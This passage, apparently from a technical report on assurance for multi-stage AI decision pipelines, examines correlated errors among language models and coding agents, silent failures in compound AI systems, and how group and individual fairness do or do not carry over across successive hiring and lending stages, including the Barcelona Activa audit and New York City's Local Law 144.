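The same reasoning applies to the lender's checkers. Suppose 10% of misreadings come from blurred payslips, and each checker misses half of these, independently of the other, and none of the rest. Each checker then misses 5% of all misreadings, and both miss the same 10% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%. This is ten times the 5% × 5% = 0.25% expected if they failed independently across all misreadings.

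Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs a voting system needs to keep its failure rate below one in a billion cases, if a single program fails on average twice in 10,000. Five would be enough if failures were independent. With a distribution of difficulty across inputs that they considered reasonable, the answer was 17. They had no measurements of this distribution, so 17 is only an illustration. They also showed that adding programs can make failure more likely. If 60% of programs get an input wrong, a majority vote of three programs gets it wrong 65% of the time.

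### Shared errors among language models

Buying models from different companies may not protect a lender from these problems, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions and a set of CVs. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the other set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

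These percentages measure how often two models' wrong answers match, not how often both models are wrong. A vote or comparison can catch two different wrong answers but not two identical ones. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. An AI judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

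Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these people may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so the 20% doesn't measure how often the models made the same mistake.

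Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured joint failures directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that k equally correlated votes are worth is

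k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

which for k = 9 and ρ = 0.39 is about 2.2. However many such models the panel had, it could never be worth more than 1 / 0.39 ≈ 2.6 votes.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such pair on average. When all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Choosing only one model from each family did not make the panel more independent, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

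People disagree about many of the pairs, so a "wrong" answer was sometimes only a minority opinion. But the panel was also worth about two independent votes on a separate test with definite right answers. Newer models have since replaced the nine that Kohli tested, but a lender should not assume that they are more independent, because more accurate models made more similar errors in Kim and colleagues' data.

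Using a different model helps more than asking the same one twice. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates on four sets of questions. Errors correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model, and at 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from two different models. Using a different kind of system may be less of an improvement than it appears. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a commercial "decision model" built for grading and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors.

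Comparing the models' answers will not always reveal the problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that shared errors produce no contradiction if they are consistent with each other. Somebody has to compare the answers with the truth, as the lender's clerks do when they check incomes against payslips.

### The 1986 experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five AI coding agents, which used 23 models between them, and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Across a million test cases, two or more of these programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they had failed independently.

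Changing the language or the system often did not stop programs from failing on the same cases. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues blame most of the errors on weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks like a mistake in geometry.

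Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. One very poor program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. The worst group of three failed on 419 cases, since voting cannot remove a fault that two of the three programs share. A lender can therefore expect a second or third model to catch occasional blunders, but cannot rely on it for difficult documents.

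### Incidents in systems with several AI components

Most of these experiments concern components that do the same job. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) studied failures in systems whose components do different jobs, such as searching documents, writing an answer and calling outside services. They collected 150 incident reports, 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymous companies. Each incident had to involve at least two AI components, have a documented cause, and either affect users or alert the engineers on call.

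| Category | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | The search index is out of date |
| Generation | 31 | The model invents facts when given irrelevant documents |
| Tools | 29 | A slow outside service holds up everything else |
| Orchestration | 28 | The system repeats a failed step endlessly |
| Integration | 24 | Two components encode text differently |

In about half of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong results while every health check passed. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a new model, but the system kept using the old model to interpret queries. The search returned mostly irrelevant documents, and the system wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained. As with the weekly payslips, each component worked correctly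 on its own, but the connection between them was wrong.

Paul and Nandy then built a test system with six components and deliberately introduced 23 faults, one for each type of failure they had identified. They ran each fault 100 times with and without each protective measure:

- A circuit breaker stops calling a component after repeated failures and sends later steps a fallback reply. It cut the average number of components that a fault reached from 3.8 to 0.4, a reduction of 89%.
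- Output checks between components, such as a minimum relevance score for retrieved documents, caught 73% of silent failures.
- Isolation gives each component its own memory, connections and request limits. It cut the share of simultaneous requests affected by a fault from 78% to 28%, a reduction of 64%.

These percentages describe one test system and should not appear in another system's assurance case as expected benefits. They don't show how many of the 150 real incidents the measures would have prevented. Paul and Nandy designed both the faults and the protections, and a real system will have a different mix of faults. They describe the results as indicative and warn that larger systems, or ones with human steps, can fail in ways the study did not test.

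The three percentages also measure different things, so nobody can combine them into a single reliability figure. The circuit breaker acts after five failures in 30 seconds, which might limit the damage from a crashed document reader but would do nothing about one misread payslip. When it acts, the lender still has to decide the affected applications some other way.

The incident counts are not enough to calculate how often each type of failure occurs without the number of requests the systems handled. The collection also leaves out failures that nobody noticed or explained, so silent failures may be more common than the reports suggest. The study is most useful to the lender as a list of faults to introduce into its own pipeline.

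### Evidence for a claim about the whole system

The best evidence for a claim about the whole pipeline is a test that runs from the documents people actually upload to the final outcome, including human review and applications that lapse. The GraphFlow pilot's 97.08% would not qualify, because it covered only one step. The lender also needs to know whether each outcome was right, which for refused applicants means running a trial that approves some of them at random.

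The lender should keep the result of every step for each application in the test, not just a total for each component. Suppose that in 1,000 applications the document reader is wrong on 20 and the risk score on 30. These totals show only that both were right on between 950 and 970 applications. If the records show that both were wrong on 12 applications, then both were right on exactly 962. The same records show how often two checkers miss the same error, so the lender does not need to assume that their misses are independent.

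Joint failures are rare, so measuring them takes a lot of data. To support a claim that the two checkers both miss the same misreading at most 0.25% of the time, the lender would need about 1,200 known misreadings without a single joint miss. Even then, a pair with a joint miss rate of 0.25% would pass this test 5% of the time. Collecting 1,200 misreadings from a reader with a 2% error rate means checking about 60,000 applications. The lender could create misreadings artificially, but it would have to argue that they are as hard to spot as real ones.

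Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical amount of testing can show that duplicated components fail independently at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software. Most assurance claims about lending involve failure rates of a few per cent, which a lender can test directly.

End-to-end tests rarely show why a failure happened, so the case also needs evidence about the parts. The lender should test each component on the inputs it receives in the live pipeline, including incorrect inputs, and introduce known errors at each step to see how many change the outcome. If some component results come from a supplier and the lender has no joint data, it can add the failure rates as in the four-step chain. This gives a safe lower limit on the chain's reliability, provided the supplier's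 results apply to the lender's mix of applications.

Joint failure data can go out of date even when every component improves. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. If the lender corrects both of its checkers using the same collection of misread payslips, each will miss fewer errors, but the errors one still misses are more likely to be missed by the other too. The lender therefore has to measure the joint failure rate again after the update.

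## Fairness between groups across successive stages

Whether two steps reject the same people affects fairness as well as reliability. Two steps of a hiring process might each reject equal shares of qualified men and women. If they reject the same women but different men, the whole process rejects a larger share of qualified men than women. An employer or lender therefore can't show that a process is fair between groups by testing each step separately.

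### Equal opportunity over two stages

Let Y = 1 for people who are qualified and Ŷ = 1 for people whom the process selects. Let A = 0 for the majority group and A = 1 for the minority. Equal opportunity holds if

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1).

For the lender, Y = 1 means that an applicant would repay. The definition puts no limit on how the process treats unqualified people.

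Exact equality is rare, so Bower and colleagues work with ratios. A process satisfies (1 + ε)-equal opportunity if it selects qualified minority applicants at a rate at least 1 + ε times that of qualified majority applicants. A positive ε gives the minority an advantage, which an employer might use to correct a known bias, and a negative ε allows the minority a lower rate.

In hiring, let X̂ = 1 for people who get an interview and Ŷ = 1 for people who get the job. Bower and colleagues make three assumptions:

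- Among people qualified for the job, the minority's interview rate is at least 1 + ε times the majority's.
- Among qualified people who had an interview, the minority's hiring rate is at least 1 + δ times the majority's.
- Nobody gets the job without an interview.

Because every hire had an interview, a qualified person in group a gets the job with probability

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(X̂ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) × P(Ŷ = 1 | X̂ = 1, Y = 1, A = a).

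If the minority's interview rate is at least 1 + ε times the majority's, and its hiring rate after an interview is at least 1 + δ times the majority's, then its hiring rate for the whole process is at least (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times the majority's. For example, if the ratios are 1.2 for interviews and 0.8 for hiring after an interview, the ratio for the whole process is 0.96.

Bower and colleagues illustrate this with 100 applicants, 90 from the majority and 10 from the minority, with the same proportion qualified in each group. The company interviews 20 people and hires 2, and never picks anyone unqualified. They compare four policies:

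| Minority's rate compared with the majority's | Majority interviewed | Minority interviewed | Majority hired | Minority hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times at interview, equal at hiring | 15 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal at interview, three times at hiring | 18 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Three times at interview, one third at hiring | 15 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| One third at interview, three times at hiring | 19.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

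To get the top row, let r be the majority's interview rate. Then 90r + 10 × 3r = 20, so r is one sixth, and the company interviews 15 majority and 5 minority applicants. Hiring a tenth of each gives 1.5 majority hires and 0.5 minority hires.

The expected result is the same whether the company favours the minority at the interview or the hiring stage. Bower and colleagues suggest that the public may find it more acceptable to favour the minority at the interview stage, and note that recruiting more minority applicants could have the same effect. In the bottom two rows, the advantage at one stage cancels the disadvantage at the other, and the minority gets a tenth of the jobs, the same as its share of applicants.

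These figures are averages, and a single round of hiring can differ from them. If a company picks two people at random from 15 majority and 5 minority interviewees, both come from the majority 55% of the time. Under the policy in the bottom row, the company will often interview nobody from the minority, and then no preference at the hiring stage can help. An employer with few vacancies would need to combine results from many rounds of hiring to test whether its process is fair.

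### Qualified for what?

The assumption about interviews is hard to meet because it concerns people qualified for the job, while CV screeners may look only for a good CV. Bower and colleagues point out that a skilled applicant may have a poor CV because nobody ever explained how to write one.

Suppose that, among applicants who could do the job, 90% of the majority group and 60% of the minority group have CVs that meet the screening standard. The screen passes every CV that meets the standard and no others, so by that measure it treats both groups identically. The interviewers then hire half of the qualified people they see from each group. The company therefore hires 45% of qualified majority applicants and 30% of qualified minority applicants, a ratio of 0.67. Neither the screening team nor the interviewers would find anything wrong in their own figures.

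A lender could have this problem with its document reader. The supplier might show that the reader is equally accurate for both groups on printed payslips, but creditworthy people in one group may be less likely to have them. The lender should define "qualified" once, in terms of the final outcome, and ask for evidence about every step using that definition. This is difficult when another organisation runs a step. Bower and colleagues hoped for a theorem that would let each organisation consider only its own decision, but left it for future work.

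### Passing every test and failing overall

Suppose both stages use the right definition of "qualified", and each accepts 80% of qualified people in both groups when the employer tests it on all applicants. In group A, both stages reject the same 20% of qualified applicants, so 80% get through. In group B, the rejections are independent, so only 80% × 80% = 64% get through. This could happen if both stages reject people in group A for lack of experience, but in group B a CV screen rejects people with foreign degrees and a video interview rejects people with strong accents.

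The multiplication result doesn't apply here because the later stage is unfair among the people who reach it. It accepts all the remaining qualified applicants in group A but only 80% of those in group B. The separate tests couldn't reveal this because, with an 80% pass rate at each stage, the final rate for either group could be anything from 60% to 80%, depending on how much the rejections overlap.

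The employer can avoid the problem by testing each stage on the people who reach it. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) proves that if the groups have equal pass rates among those who reach each stage, their final rates are also equal. An equivalent test compares the share of each group's original applicants who remain after each stage. In the example, those shares are 80% for both groups after the CV screen, but 80% and 64% after the video interview.

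A process can also fail because small differences between groups multiply across stages. In the earlier example, the CV screen and the interview each had a selection-rate ratio of 90%, which gave 81% overall. In the United States, the four-fifths rule treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) stress in *Auditing the Audits* that this is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination. If the ratio is 90% at each of three stages, every stage passes, but the whole process fails because its ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%.

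The overall ratio between two groups' pass rates is the product of the ratios at each stage, if each stage's rate is the share of people reaching that stage who pass it. In a three-stage process, each stage would need a ratio of about 0.93 to guarantee an overall ratio of 0.8. A process can also meet the 0.8 threshold overall when one stage falls below it, since stage ratios of 0.75 and 1.2 give an overall ratio of 0.9.

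The 0.8 benchmark is less useful when most applicants are approved. Suppose the lender refuses 5% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 7% in group B, because it refers twice as large a share of group B to staff. The ratio of approval rates is 93 / 95 = 0.98, well above the benchmark, yet creditworthy applicants in group B are 1.4 times as likely to be refused. The lender's fairness claim should therefore limit the difference in refusal rates directly.

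### Repairing an existing pipeline

An employer that finds an unfair result may not be able to replace its tests quickly. *Multi Stage Screening* (Blum, Stangl and Vakilian, 2022) therefore keeps the tests fixed and changes only who advances after each one. In its simplest example, a test passes every qualified person in group A, 80% of qualified people in group B and half of the unqualified people in both groups.

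The employer could advance a random 80% of the group A applicants who pass, or advance everyone in group B whatever their result. Both policies satisfy equal opportunity. If the groups are the same size and half of each is qualified, 64% of the people who advance are qualified under the first policy and 57% under the second.

Blum and colleagues prove that lowering every group to the pass rate of the worst-off group gives the highest possible precision, which is the share of qualified people among those who reach the final interview. But this repair doesn't help any qualified person in group B who failed the test. It also uses group membership to turn away people who passed, which discrimination law may forbid. If the employer is not allowed to use group membership, the best fair policy can be much worse, and in some cases it has to ignore every test.

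An employer that selects people in several stages can correct for differences between groups once at the start or at every stage. Both approaches give the same precision, but correcting every stage can reject more qualified people. Suppose one test passes 100% of qualified people in group A and 80% in group B, and the next test does the reverse. Overall, 80% of qualified people in each group pass both tests, so no correction is needed. Equalising the groups after each test would reduce both overall pass rates to 64%.

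Blum and colleagues assume that a person's chance of passing a test depends only on their group and whether they are qualified. Rejections of qualified people in the same group are then independent from one test to the next. In the example where two stages each accept 80% of both groups, their formula would give no correction, even though the final rates are 80% and 64%. An employer needs records of how the same people did at every stage before it can rely on this correction.

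Emelianov and colleagues found a larger loss of precision when the number of places at each stage is limited. In two-stage simulations on three standard datasets, the best process that was fair only at the end had up to 1.6 times the precision of the best process that was fair at both stages. They describe this as a 60% reduction, but a ratio of 1.6 is a reduction of 37.5%, such as from 80% to 50%. Blum and colleagues found no such loss because they let fewer people reach the interview. If the employer has to fill a fixed number of places, it must replace the qualified people it loses, and some of the replacements will be unqualified.

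Another option is to collect more information about the group that the tests measure less accurately. *Efficient Candidate Screening Under Multiple Tests and Implications for Fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2020) shows that if results are noisier for one group, an employer who gives both groups the same number of tests and applies the same rule won't get the same outcomes for both. Extra tests for the group with noisier results can equalise the error rates. The lender might ask self-employed applicants for more documents, but they would face more work and longer delays, and some would withdraw.

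A repair can also fail because the employer has data only on the people it selected. *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (2023) warns that a model trained on people who were hired can meet a fairness requirement in training and still be very unfair to future applicants, who are more varied. Its method assumes that every candidate had some chance of selection at each stage. A lender that refuses every high-risk applicant violates this assumption, which is another reason to approve some applicants at random.

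Later stages can undo a fairness correction made earlier, even if nobody in them is biased. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) studied a common policy of shortlisting equal numbers of men and women. They used records of about 799,000 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies to estimate how recruiters and hiring managers would score each applicant, then simulated the policy for jobs where most applicants were men. On average, women were 31% of applicants and 50% of the shortlist, but only 41% of the finalists. In engineering and technical jobs, women were 36% of the finalists.

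Women can still get fewer than half the jobs when a company balances its shortlist between men and women, because it has to accept women with lower screening scores to do so. If the hiring manager looks for the same things as the screening algorithm, these women will tend to do worse at the interview too. In the model, balancing the shortlist has no effect on who gets hired if screening and interview scores are perfectly correlated, and women get half the jobs if the scores are uncorrelated. The estimated correlation averaged 0.43.

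A test of the interview stage alone would be misleading. Women fall from 50% of the shortlist to 41% of finalists, so they pass at about 0.7 times the men's rate. This is below the four-fifths benchmark, even though the simulated manager applies the same cutoff to everyone. Over both stages, women advance at about 1.5 times the men's rate. Parasurama and Ipeirotis recommend a screening algorithm that looks for good candidates whom managers tend to overlook. In their simulations, this increased the share of women with little loss of quality, but no company has yet shown the same result in actual hiring.

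*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) presents a method meant to correct individual decisions within one screening tool. The method sets an applicant's protected attributes, such as sex and race, and their close proxies to the advantaged group's values, then checks whether the decision changes. Correcting the decisions that changed raised the selection-rate ratio substantially but not to parity, because the remaining features, such as education, also correlated with group membership.

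Reviewing the 5% of decisions the method ranked highest found 55% of the people the tool had harmed. But Barach defines harm using the same recalculated score that produces the ranking, so this is weak evidence that the method would find discrimination as measured by an independent standard. The tests used census and criminal justice data and did not include hiring records or later stages.

### The Barcelona Activa audit

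Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited a real hiring process from beginning to end. Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, uses a commercial platform called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. The audit covered about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. The process has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
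2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns a set of matching profiles.
6. The analyst reviews the profiles and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people from the shortlist and decides whom to hire.

The agency keeps no record of the keywords, the profiles that TalentClue left out, or the analysts' reasons. Analysts can filter by sex and age, but nobody records whether they do. TalentClue's owner did not disclose how it matches and ranks people.

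Overall, men and women did about equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. The shortlisting stage looked very different:

| Comparison | Shortlisting rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men, salary below €15,000 | 9.53% and 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Women and men, €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% and 9.45% | 0.786 |
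| Women and men, above €24,000 | 6.74% and 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Women and men, part-time jobs | 12.12% and 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Women and men, full-time jobs | 9.00% and 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Women and men aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% and 13.3% | 0.77 |
| Non-binary candidates and men | 3.51% and 11.89% | 0.295 |

Women were also matched with vacancies that paid an average of €1,147 a year less. This gap appeared in 15 of 20 sectors, so the choice of sector alone does not explain it. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force but were missing from the data. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether they had never registered, searches had excluded them or someone had removed their records.

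The ratios for salary and full-time work are based on large samples. Galdón-Clavell reports more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, but this is hard to reconcile with the statement that 24% of all entries lack a gender, which would leave only about 378,000 entries with one. The salary results must also omit many entries, because men's shortlisting rate was below 10% in all three salary bands but 11.89% overall.

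The result for non-binary candidates comes from only 285 entries, about 10 of which led to a shortlist, and one person can account for several entries. The agency forwarded none of these candidates to employers, but this adds little evidence because the expected number would be only 1.5 even at the 0.518% rate for Spanish candidates.

The figures by country of origin are even less reliable. Candidates from outside the EU had a shortlisting ratio of 0.631 compared with Spanish candidates, based on a reported 242 entries. But the audit also gives their forwarding rate as 0.077%, which is impossible for a group of that size because forwarding one candidate would give a rate of 0.4%.

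The audit's main limit is that its data don't cover candidates' skills or experience. The ratios compare all women with all men, so they can't show whether qualified women had the same chance as qualified men. A ratio of 0.786 could be consistent with equal opportunity if fewer of the women matched with mid-salary vacancies met the requirements, but it would understate the problem if the women were better qualified on average.

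Under the definition in *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), testing equal opportunity in hiring requires a record of who was qualified. Treating everyone who was hired as qualified would not provide that record. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, warn that records of employers' and candidates' actions mix qualifications with personal preferences and with who was visible in the search results.

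The overall parity is uncertain because the agency doesn't systematically collect results after it sends out a shortlist. Employers' choices may have offset the gap at shortlisting, or there may still be a gap that the incomplete hiring records don't show. The audit also can't separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the mix of candidates.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates also halved, from about 18% to 9%. That would shrink any gap, but this one shrank by four fifths. Galdón-Clavell reasonably concludes that organisations should monitor fairness continuously, but also has a commercial interest in that conclusion as the head of Eticas, a company that audits AI systems. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González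 Sendino, 2025) describes software that Eticas built to help employers comply with New York City's audit law.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, allows employers to use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law's definition of such a tool covers software whose score, classification or recommendation serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" (quoted in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

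If the tool selects people, the audit has to give the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and divide each rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool produces scores, the audit instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor result and still comply.

The median can be a poor guide to how employers use the scores. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women are interviewed at a third of the rate of men.

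The law also doesn't require an audit of the whole hiring process. According to Lam and colleagues, an audit must at least analyze the automated tool, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules do not specify whether it should go further. An employer with three tools, each with a ratio of 0.9, could publish three reassuring audits while the process as a whole had a ratio of 0.729. The required statistics also leave out age, so an auditor would not have to report that everyone over 55 was missing.

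Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit under the New York law would have found no discrimination at Barcelona Activa, because men and women were hired at similar rates. But such an audit would measure whom the tool selects, not whom employers hire. An auditor could not have calculated TalentClue's selection rates from the agency's data, because nobody recorded the profiles it left out.

Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found that only about 5% of 391 employers had posted one. This does not prove that the rest broke the law, because employers have wide discretion over whether their software counts as a covered tool. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and had found 116 audits by early November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of them use software to track applicants, according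 to an industry report. The researchers knew of no public register of audits, and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

There are reasons to doubt the good results in published audits. Wright and colleagues collected 13 audit reports containing 386 ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. Galdón-Clavell describes this as 96% of audits, but Gerchick and colleagues make clear that it is 96% of individual ratios. The about 15 ratios at or below 0.8 could all come from one report or be spread over all 13. Employers whose tools do badly also have an incentive to stop using them, or to decide that the law does not apply, before they have to publish anything.

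Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fall below the four-fifths benchmark once the audits accounted for applicants whose sex or race was unknown. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 400 men, 180 of 400 women, and 40 of 200 applicants who did not state their sex. Without the last group, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.9. If everyone in that group were a woman, the tool would have advanced 220 of 600 women, and the ratio would be 0.73.

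## Fairness between similar individuals when decisions are combined

A lender could approve equal shares of men and women and still treat two nearly identical applicants very differently. Individual fairness, which compares people in pairs, rules out such differences in treatment.

### The definition

Let D(u, v) be the distance between two people for a particular task, from 0 if they are identical for that task to 1 if they are as different as possible. A classifier C may use some randomness, so C(u) is a probability distribution over the outcomes that person u could get. C is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

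d(C(u), C(v)) ≤ D(u, v).

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, d is the difference between two applicants' chances of approval. If the distance between two applicants is 0.1, the lender may approve one with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.6, but not 0.5.

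Treating everyone the same always satisfies the definition. A lender that wants to distinguish between applicants has to do so gradually, for example by slowly lowering the probability of approval as the risk score rises.

### Later steps that see only a label

Individual fairness carries over when later steps use a fair output and no other information about the person. Suppose the risk model labels each applicant as low, medium or high risk. One applicant gets these labels with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a similar applicant gets them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.1. If the lender approves everyone with a low label and a random half of those with a medium label, the applicants' chances of approval are 0.65 and 0.55. The difference is still 0.1, and no rule based on the label alone could make it larger.

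To prove this, let P(o) and Q(o) be the two people's probabilities of getting label o, and let K(a | o) be the probability that anyone with label o ends up with outcome a. The distance between their final outcomes is

½ Σₐ |Σₒ K(a | o) (P(o) − Q(o))| ≤ ½ Σₒ |P(o) − Q(o)| Σₐ K(a | o) = ½ Σₒ |P(o) − Q(o)|,

because the probabilities K(a | o) for a given label add up to 1. The last expression is the distance between the labels.

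The proof holds only if K is the same for both people. If staff also read the applicants' files, then when the label is medium they might always approve the first applicant and never the second. The chances of approval would then be 0.8 and 0.4. A lender that relies on this result therefore needs evidence that later steps receive only the label.

### Decisions that compete for the same person

Dwork and Ilvento studied what happens when different tasks compete for a person, as when two advertisers want the only advertising slot on a web page. Suppose Ana and Ben are identical for the purposes of a job advert, and the employer bids for the slot with probability 0.5 for each of them. A seller of household goods bids with probability 0.2 for Ana and 0.6 for Ben, and always outbids the employer when both bid. If the bids are independent, Ana sees the job advert with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4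 and Ben with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

The employer treated Ana and Ben identically, and the seller may have had a good reason to treat them differently, such as Ben's interest in buying furniture. But they are alike in every way that matters for the job, so any difference in their chances of seeing the job advert is unfair.

Tossing a coin when both advertisers bid reduces the difference but does not remove it. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no tie-breaking rule preserves fairness for all fair classifiers if each task has some pairs of people who are neither identical nor as different as possible. They expect the problem to be common in practice, and cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which job adverts meant to be gender-neutral reached people unevenly because other advertisers were competing for certain groups.

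An employer could also exploit the effect deliberately. If it wanted few women to see an advert for a technical job, it could aggressively advertise a single management vacancy to people whose CVs emphasise teamwork, expecting more of them to be women.

Their remedy, RandomizeThenClassify, first picks a task at random, with the same probabilities for everyone, and then runs only that task's classifier. If the website picks each advertiser half the time, Ana and Ben both see the job advert with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Picking a task with probability t multiplies every difference in its classifier's output by t, so a fair classifier stays fair. The website can do this without the advertisers cooperating.

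The drawback is that the slot is empty more often, because the website doesn't offer it to the other advertiser when the chosen one declines.

| Method | Ana sees job advert | Ben sees job advert | Ana sees any advert | Ben sees any advert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller has priority | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Coin toss if both bid | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| RandomizeThenClassify | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
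| Employer adjusts its bids | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The last row shows that a combined decision can be fair even when one of its parts is unfair. The slot is free for the employer with probability 0.8 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben. If the employer halves its probability of bidding for Ana to 0.25 and leaves Ben's at 0.5, both see the job advert with probability 0.2. An auditor who tested the employer's bidding alone would find that it treated two identical people very differently.

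This repair does not help Ben and makes Ana worse off. It also depends on knowing exactly how the seller behaves. If the seller stopped advertising, Ana would see the job advert with probability 0.25 and Ben with probability 0.5, so the repair would itself be unfair.

### Several chances and several hurdles

People who need a loan or a college place can often apply to several institutions and need only one to accept them. Suppose each of five lenders approves one applicant with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.2, and that a difference of 0.1 is fair. If the decisions are independent, the applicants' chances of getting at least one loan are

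1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41 and 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

The difference has grown to 0.26 although every lender was fair. With more applications, both chances approach 1 and the difference shrinks, but it doesn't fall below 0.1 until the 22nd application. Few people apply that often, and Dwork and Ilvento note that many credit enquiries can lower an applicant's credit score.

Suppose two people each make two independent applications, and each application is accepted with probability p for one person and q for the other. Their chances of at least one acceptance differ by |p − q| × (2 − p − q). This is larger than the difference for a single application, |p − q|, if p + q is less than 1, and smaller if p + q is more than 1. Dwork and Ilvento prove a more general version. If a set of lenders is fair in combination and gives everyone at least a 50% chance of a loan, adding another fair lender that accepts everyone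 with probability at least 50% keeps the combination fair.

These results assume that everyone applies to the same lenders. If two identical people each have a 0.2 chance with any lender, and one applies once and the other twice, their chances of at least one approval are 0.2 and 0.36. The lenders' decisions may also be correlated. If all five used the same model and always agreed, extra applications would help neither applicant in the first example. Their chances would stay at 0.1 and 0.2, and the difference would stay within the limit only for that reason.

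The effect is reversed in the loan pipeline, where an applicant has to pass every step. If two applicants pass each of two independent steps with probabilities p and q respectively, their chances of passing both differ by |p − q| × (p + q). This is larger than the difference at a single step if p + q is more than 1. Most creditworthy applicants pass most steps, so a lender should expect differences to grow. If one applicant passes each of five independent steps with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8, their overall chances are 0.59 and 0.33.

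Changing one step's pass probability changes the product of all of them by at most the same amount, because the other factors are at most 1. The overall difference is therefore at most the sum of the differences at each step, and an assurance case can use this limit. To keep the overall difference within 0.1 over five steps, the lender could require a difference of at most 0.02 at each. The steps need not be independent if this requirement holds for two people who have had the same results so far.

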